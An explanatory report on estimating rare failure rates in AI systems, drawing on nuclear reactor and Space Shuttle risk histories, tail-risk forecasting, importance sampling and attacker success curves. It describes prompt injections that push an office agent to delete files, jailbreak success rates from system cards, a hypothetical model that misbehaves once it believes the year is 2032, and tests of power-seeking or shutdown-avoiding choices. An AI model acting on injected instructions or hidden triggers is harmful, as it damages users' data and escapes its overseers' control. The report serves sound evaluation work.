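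When failures are rare, leaving out even an unlikely scenario can substantially change the estimate. Suppose the evaluator moves a weight of 0.01 from "use as before" to "something else". The failure rate in this new scenario is unknown, but if it were between zero and 500 per 100,000, the rate for hostile content, the average would be between 4.2 and 9.2 per 100,000. A scenario with a 1% chance could therefore more than double the estimate, and the effect could be larger if the scenario involved inputs more dangerous than any in the tests.

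The average can also look more certain than it is. An evaluator who was sure that hostile content would make up 0.73% of tasks, with unfamiliar tools still at 2.9%, would also report 4.2 failures per 100,000. They would expect about 420 irreversible losses in ten million tasks, give or take 20. The three scenarios also average about 420 losses, but with a 70% chance of about 108, a 20% chance of about 450 and a 10% chance of about 2,560. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. For the office agent, the chance of more than 1,000 losses is about 10% in the three-scenario estimate and practically zero in the estimate that assumes a known task mix.

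## How past catastrophe estimates for reactors and spacecraft held up

Before anyone modelled AI risks, engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophe by dividing the path to it into steps, as SaferAI does for cyberattacks. Two of their estimates, for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, are now old enough to compare with what happened later.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts about the chance of a reactor accident that could kill 3,400 people. The commission put it at around one in a million per reactor per year but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

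The commission later started a much more detailed study, which its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling independently fails once in 100 times it is needed, this path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years.

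The team added up all the paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980, the chance of at least one core melt would be about 1 in 200 per year. The team thought its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five. It also calculated that the chance of an accident at any of the 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

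Operating experience could not confirm the study's estimate. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, and that difference depended entirely on its analysis being right.

### The 1978 review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group of seven, including past critics and past defenders of the study. In its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Harold Lewis, the group's chairman, said "That's exactly right" when the interviewer on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme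 The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, asked whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could check.

The Rasmussen team estimated the chance that three adjacent control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in every hundred affects all three, it is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these, 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher, and nothing in the data favoured either method. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and they would have preferred the team to report only bounds.

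Lewis and colleagues had other reasons for wanting wider error bounds. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. It had ignored operators' ability to improvise, which made the estimate too high, and had dealt poorly with single events that disable several systems at once, which may have made it too low. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the team thought.

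But the reviewers considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had identified small leaks, human errors and transients (events that require a reactor to shut down) as important sources of risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study had also found that a valve problem was the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had since dealt with it. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

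In a statement its chairman sent to Congress, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs and rank accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account.

If every path is three times as likely as the analysts think, the total is wrong but the ranking is still right. A missing path is a bigger problem because it makes the total too low and is also left out of the ranking.

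### Fifteen thousand reactor-years

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history of the project, the accident restored the study's reputation. It began with a transient and continued with a small leak and operator errors, all of which the study had emphasised. However, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the accident mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor the study had left out.

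Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the 1975 study's estimate and within its uncertainty factor of five. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate and outside that range.

The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was probably too low, but not absurdly so. Three accidents are not much evidence. At the estimated rate, the expected number in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.75, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. Excluding Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the study did not cover, leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is about 17%. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents would make the estimate look worse.

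The study's estimate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years held up better than one attempt to correct it. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the study's error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that its mean estimate was most likely 12 times too high. A rate 12 times lower would imply only about 0.06 core melts in 15,000 reactor-years.

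### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

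The managers had little basis for this figure. Nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had included 121 failures, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for a solid-fuel rocket slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also took warning signs as evidence of safety. When hot gas eroded a rubber seal to a depth of one-third of its radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three because a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all.

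In 2011, NASA used its latest risk model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues report NASA's result for the first flight as 1 in 12, but a press account on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. The table compares these estimates with two more from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The last column assumes the same risk on every flight.

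| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Implied chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| NASA before *Challenger*, according to its later shuttle director | 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Study for NASA just after the accident | 1 in 78 | 28% |
| NASA's retrospective figure for the first flight | 1 in 12 | 89% |

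The *Challenger* accident is strong evidence against the first two estimates, but does little to distinguish between the other three. The 24 successful flights before it were weak evidence of safety, since they ruled out only loss rates above about 12%. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The engineers were close to this long-run average, although the early flights were probably much more dangerous than they thought. The retrospective figures come from a model, and they benefit from hindsight about which accidents happened.

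Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the Shuttle's risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the programme, but in steps. It hardly improved during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell significantly only after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents had made those causes obvious. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA, to avoid using Freon, changed how it applied insulating foam.

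Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk without what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that a detailed risk study just before *Challenger* would have understated the risk by a factor of about five, which suggests an estimate of around 1 in 50. The study would also have ranked the dangers wrongly, because it would have missed some of the most important ones. But its estimate would have been far closer than that of the managers, who were wrong by a factor of about 10,000. This supports the National Research Council's advice after the accident. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle*, the council found that NASA relied too much on qualitative assessments and told it to make more use of probabilities.

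### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not-A) · P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then

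P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

This is about one in ten million, or 100 times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a lower reported risk would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Under the same two assumptions about flaws, the risk would still be about one in ten million.

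Ord and colleagues think that 1 in 1,000 is optimistic for the chance that an analysis is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for an earlier particle collider, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. It mistakenly counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. The collider had run for five years before anyone corrected this.

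For less extreme estimates, the correction can be negligible. The same two assumptions would increase the 1 in 20,000 risk of a core melt by only 0.1%. The reactor and Shuttle estimates were wrong because they left things out, a more ordinary kind of error whose probability is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

### What to put in the second term

The hardest number to justify is P(X | not-A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, P(X | not-A) must be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They think anyone who claims it is that low should have to justify the claim.

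One way to choose the risk to assume if a safety argument is wrong is to use the estimate we would have made without the argument. For the Shuttle, that could have been the engineers' 1 in 100, which roughly matched the record of other rockets. Someone who was 99% sure that the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right, and otherwise trusted the engineers, should have put the risk at about 1.1 in 10,000, or 11 times the managers' figure.

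Benjamin and colleagues instead suggest a margin based on past programmes. For a new system, they would add between one and nine times the calculated risk to cover unknown and underappreciated dangers. The highest margins are for new technology developed in a great hurry, with safety a low priority. This method is easier to apply, but most of the data come from spaceflight, where losses were common. Adding nine times the calculated risk turns one in a billion into one in 100 million, while the worked example above gives one in ten million. For extremely small risks, the flawed-argument formula seems the safer guide, because there is no reason for the harm from a mistake in the argument to shrink in proportion to the calculated risk.

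Ord and colleagues answer several objections:

- *A flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.* This is true in general, but when the stated risk is one in a billion there is almost no room below it.
- *No argument is ever certain, so the problem can't be solved.* A second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three layers: black holes should decay, any that didn't should be unable to lose their electric charge, and any that could do both would have destroyed stars that we can still see.
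- *The formula would forbid dropping a pencil.* With no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.
- *Their own argument might be flawed.* If it has a 90% chance of being wrong, a correction from one in a billion to one in a million still leaves a risk of about one in ten million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies the lessons of *Challenger* to AI, addresses the related worry that if tiny probabilities are taken seriously, anyone could block anything by alleging a big enough disaster. It argues that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice.

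The office agent's nominal rate of 1.08 failures per 100,000 tasks also depends on an argument, which assumes, among other things, that the grader recognised every destructive action. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the agent would in that case fail as often on all tasks as it did on hostile content, the rate rises to about 6.1 per 100,000. Another million trials with the same grader would barely change that figure. A second team could reduce it by independently checking a sample of the logs, particularly the routine tasks that the grader passed.

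## Experiments that extrapolate from small tests to rare failures

AI developers can run a model on the same input thousands of times and count the failures, whereas reactor analysts could not run a plant thousands of times to see how often its core melted. Researchers use these counts to identify inputs that come close to causing failures and to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

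### From pass or fail to a probability

An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it causes a failure on any one run. An evaluator can estimate it by running the input many times with the model's usual randomness and calculating the share of runs that fail. An input that passed its first test may turn out to fail once in 500 runs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests and ran each request 10,000 times. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, were 0.3% and 17.9%.

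Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes may explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would get at least one flag even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. For Olmo, 17.9% of requests got at least one flag, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about one harmless answer in 50,000.

The inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose a model receives a million different inputs. One has an elicitation probability of 50%, and each of the others has one in a billion. The expected number of failures is 0.501, and the one bad input contributes 0.5 of that. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs from this set would miss the bad one 99.9% of the time. But small probabilities can also add up. If 500,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability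 of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

Elicitation probabilities would also show whether the office agent's 50 failures on hostile content came from a few documents that always cause a failure or from a small risk in every document.

### A straight line through the worst results

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of inputs rises fairly predictably as the set grows. Its method uses this pattern to forecast the risk from many more inputs than the evaluator has tested.

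The evaluator first measures the elicitation probability p of each test input and converts it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line fitted to scores always predicts a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S be the share of inputs whose score exceeds ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores,

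ln S = aψ + b

where a is negative. They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S = 1/n then gives the score that one input in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The last step converts this score back to a probability. In effect, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the evaluator reruns the office agent many times on each of 1,000 hostile documents. One document in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 5%, and the worst of the 1,000 has 20%. From the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level, −ln p falls from 3.00 to 1.61, which is 54% of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in documents, it falls to 0.86 and then 0.46. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore 42% for the worst of 10,000 documents and 63% for the worst of 100,000.

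Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. One of them, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is straight on this scale, while the other two would give a line that bends. Jones and colleagues offer an intuitive argument for choosing the Gumbel family, based on how language models improve with more training, but the main support for the choice is that the forecasts worked reasonably well.

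They use the fitted line to forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. In the example, it is 63% for 100,000 documents.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one document in 23,000 makes the agent fail more than half the time.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model runs once on each of n inputs. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues simulate it by drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results, and from the fitted line for the few inputs that are more extreme than the test could cover.

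### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a language model wrote 100,000 different prompts. Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and used the results to forecast the worst-query risk for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They forecast aggregate risk for deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, reusing some prompts.

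In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, or a key word within it, instead of sampling repeatedly. This takes much less compute because it needs only one pass through the model, but it misses every other way to word a harmful answer.

The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts, so ordinary prompts largely determine its estimate of the extremes. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

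| Quantity | Error of the straight-line method | Error of the log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 20 | 300 |

For worst-query risk, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is useful for rough estimates, but an evaluator can't tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

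More reassuringly, the straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it in half of cases, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring what an evaluator cares about, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key word that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, partly because the worst prompts had high elicitation probabilities and a forecast can't exceed 1. The method correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst test prompt elicited the key word less than half the time but the worst deployment prompt did so more than half the time.

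The method also worked without hostile prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers gave each set to a model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The worst-query forecasts were wrong by about 14% on average, compared with 32% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

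One weakness is that each forecast depends on only ten points. Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the input at the top 1% of the test and one in 100,000 for the input at the top 0.1%. A line through these two points predicts 0.13% for the worst of a million inputs. Doubling the second measurement to two in 100,000 would raise the prediction to 0.55%, more than four times as high.

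The deployments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. A popular product may receive billions of inputs, so a forecast from 1,000 tests would have to cover a deployment a million times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, but they could not check this. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models for writing hostile prompts, their forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

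### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

In all these experiments, the test and deployment inputs came from the same distribution. The attackers were also non-adaptive, meaning they did not change their prompts in response to the model's answers. Real attackers can make repeated attempts and learn from them. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier traffic and hope that past use will often be representative of future use, but they did not study what happens when it isn't.

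The method can handle a change in volume. Suppose hostile content grows from 0.1% to 5% of ten million office tasks, while the kinds of documents stay the same. The number of hostile documents rises from 10,000 to 500,000, and the forecast elicitation probability for the worst one rises from 42% to 74%. The expected number of failures on hostile content grows much more, from 50 to 2,500, because it is the number of hostile documents times their average elicitation probability, which does not change.

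The fitted line describes the tail of one distribution, so it may not apply if the kind of document changes. The table compares the hostile documents from the earlier example with an invented new type, such as meeting invitations with hidden instructions.

| Share of documents at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability, tested type | Elicitation probability, new type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1% |
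| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 42% | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 82% |

The new type looks safer in a test of 100 documents but is more dangerous in a deployment of 100,000. An evaluator who assumed the same slope and moved the line down to match the result at 1 in 100 would seriously underestimate the risk.

Fitting a separate line to each class of input avoids this mistake if the test includes enough inputs from each class. But if invitations make up 1% of a 1,000-document test, the evaluator has only ten of them. The ten highest scores for invitations are then all ten scores, most of which come from ordinary invitations, so they are little help in estimating the extremes. If the test contains no invitations, the evaluator can't fit a line for them at all.

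### Importance sampling

Extreme-value forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities. If an input elicits a failure with a probability of one in 10,000, measuring that probability well by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of runs. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it over-samples failures and then corrects for the over-sampling. Kim and colleagues applied it to the inputs to their maths tests, and Angell and colleagues apply it to a model's outputs.

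They use a second model, called the proposal, which fails more often than the model under test. Write t(y) for the probability that the tested model produces output y, and s(y) for the probability that the proposal does. After k runs of the proposal, the estimated elicitation probability is

(1/k) · Σ t(y) / s(y)

where the sum includes only the runs that failed. The ratio t(y)/s(y) is the weight of each failure, and it is small when the proposal makes that failure much more likely.

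Suppose a certain hostile document makes the office agent delete files in one run out of 10,000, and makes a proposal version delete them in one run out of five. Each deletion by the proposal version has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 proposal runs end in a deletion, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001, which is correct. With 500 runs of the original agent, the evaluator would have only a 5% chance of seeing any deletions.

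Angell and colleagues create the proposal by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They find these numbers by comparing the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They also blend the steered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few words, because the correction works best when the two models are similar. They then choose the settings by running a search on 10% of the requests.

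On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples from the proposal generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain samples. Across all tests, including those for flattery and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful output in 10,000 plain samples, so it confirms the method for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000 but not far below that.

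The researchers also used xAI's Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose 10,000-fold, from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 1.4 × 10⁻³ with the most dangerous rewording. The lower figure is too small to confirm by plain sampling, but plain sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. If ordinary rewording can have such large effects, the result for one test prompt is weak evidence of how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

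Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as an evaluation set to predict the worst elicitation probability in the other 70%, the deployment set. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both sets.

### Failures that the proposal misses

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the elicitation probability if the proposal makes some failures more common but not others. Suppose the office agent also overwrites files in three out of 10,000 runs on the same hostile document, while the proposal does so only once in a million runs. The true elicitation probability is now 0.0004, but 500 runs of the proposal would almost certainly include no overwriting, so the estimate would stay near 0.0001.

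The method is still formally unbiased, because the average over all batches is correct. But only about one in 2,000 batches of 500 runs includes an overwrite, which has a weight of 300 and raises that batch's estimate to 0.6. Nearly every evaluator would therefore report a probability four times too low, and could not detect the error from their data.

The mathematics requires that the proposal can produce every output that the tested model can. Angell and colleagues meet this condition by blending the original model into the proposal, but some outputs can still be too rare to appear in the sample. A proposal steered towards known kinds of harm may therefore miss the unfamiliar kinds that an evaluator most needs to discover.

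The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend it to longer interactions by multiplying the weights from each step. This could be difficult for an agent, because a few runs may determine the estimate. If the weight at each of 20 steps is either 2 or 1/2, for example, the final weights can range from about one millionth to about a million.

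### Estimates from inside the model

Sometimes no practical search can find a failing input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into a 256-digit binary number. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random instead gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

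*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating failure probabilities from a model's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and the evaluator can calculate this without ever seeing one. But if the features always occur together, the true probability is 1%. The Rasmussen team multiplied probabilities in the same way for its control rods, so its estimate was open to the same error.

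Wu and Hilton tested several methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They used each method to estimate the probability of a harmless event, a particular token (a word or part of a word) being the model's top prediction for a random input. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with more than four billion runs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

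Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that favoured the token. The best internal method split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined the first part from each run with the second part from each of the other runs. If the parts are independent, this turns 65,000 real runs into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best results, but the internal method also beat plain sampling.

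That ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Evaluators could not do this in practice because they would not know the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses the same models and tokens without this adjustment. It reports that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the internal method gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens.

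The same paper introduces a method that moves towards the rare event in stages. It estimates the chance of getting from each stage to the next and multiplies these chances together, so six steps with a probability of 1/10 each would give one in a million. It samples internal activations, instead of text, from a distribution fitted to real activations. The new method was less biased than the older method based on activations, but its errors varied more between tokens and included some severe underestimates. It came first or tied for first when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older method did better when underestimates counted much more, as they probably should for catastrophic failures.

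Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated probabilities without running the network. They start from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation would give an estimate of zero about 99% of the time.

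These were simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training creates patterns in the weights that the method does not track, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. For now, the result is promising in theory, but an evaluator can't apply it to a product.

Even a method that worked on trained models would need a distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists real-world inputs among the unsolved parts of the programme. It points out that nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help instead of relationship advice, so someone has to measure it.

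In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) suggests a way to look for dangerous behaviour without knowing the deployment distribution. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write fake news from 2032 that convinces the model, but they can randomise names and other details so widely that a few combinations would convince it. A good estimator would then give dangerous behaviour a probability above zero, even if nobody generated a convincing combination.

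That probability would not be a failure rate in deployment, because the testers chose the distribution to be broad rather than realistic. For example, a model with an estimated failure probability of one in a trillion on such inputs might still fail on every task from 2032 onward.

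## Failure rates when an attacker chooses the inputs

An average failure rate is of little use for estimating risk when an attacker is searching for inputs that cause failures, because the attacker needs only one, however rare it is in ordinary use.

A more useful quantity is the chance that an attacker succeeds with a given budget, measured in attempts, hours of work or money. A success curve shows how this chance rises with the budget. The chance also depends on the attacker's access, meaning what they know about the system and how much of its responses they can see.

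### Equal averages, different curves

The office agent failed in 0.5% of its trials with hostile content. Treat each trial as one attempt on a target, where a target is one customer's set-up together with one harmful goal. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.5% per attempt, this is 63% for 200 attempts and over 99% for 1,000.

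But the same 0.5% could come from 1% of targets that fail half the time and 99% that never fail. In that case, 200 attempts per target would succeed on only 1% of targets, and another 800 would not raise that share.

When p varies between targets, the success rate after n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all of them. Each increase in p adds less to this expression than the one before, so variation between targets always puts the curve below the one for equal targets with the same average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the variation with a beta distribution, fitted to a small number of attempts per target. If its parameters are α and β, the success rate after n attempts is

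1 − B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The middle column of the table uses α = 0.1 and β = 19.9, which also have an average of 0.5%.

| Attempts per target | All targets equal | Beta distribution | 1% fail half the time, the rest never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 63% | 22% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 33% | 1.0% |

Repeated attempts on the same target show how much vulnerability varies between targets. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed, so the success rate is the average of pᵏ across targets, where p is the chance that a single attempt on a given target succeeds. If p averages 0.5%, the success rate for two attempts is 0.0025% when all targets are equally vulnerable, and 0.25% when p is 50% for 1% of targets and zero for the rest.

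The office agent's evaluator may only need the logs to see whether the failures are concentrated in a few targets. Suppose the 10,000 hostile trials were 100 attempts on each of 100 targets. The 50 failures would involve about 39 targets if all were equally vulnerable, but they could also all come from one. In that case, the evaluator has found one weak target in 100, and the 95% upper limit on the share of weak targets is 4.7%. The average failure rate is far less certain than it would be with 50 independent failures.

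Variation protects most customers from an attacker who wants one particular company's files, but it helps little against an attacker who will take any company's. Someone who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 companies can expect about five successes in each of the three columns.

### Success curves in system cards

A refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks does not determine how an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. But if the same 8.5% of requests always got through, an attacker who knew one of them would need only one attempt.

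Some system cards, the reports that developers publish about tests of their models, give attack success rates by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests by the security firm Gray Swan that put hostile instructions in content that agents read. The attacks tried to cause irreversible harm, such as destroying or leaking data, across 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they had worked on several models. The reported results exclude models that competition participants had targeted, so nobody had tailored the attacks to the models being compared.

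The table also includes results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a Gray Swan benchmark, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That row is not comparable with the others because the attacks were different. The last column applies the formula for equal targets to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | Prediction if all targets were equal |
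| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15 attempts) | 8.6% |
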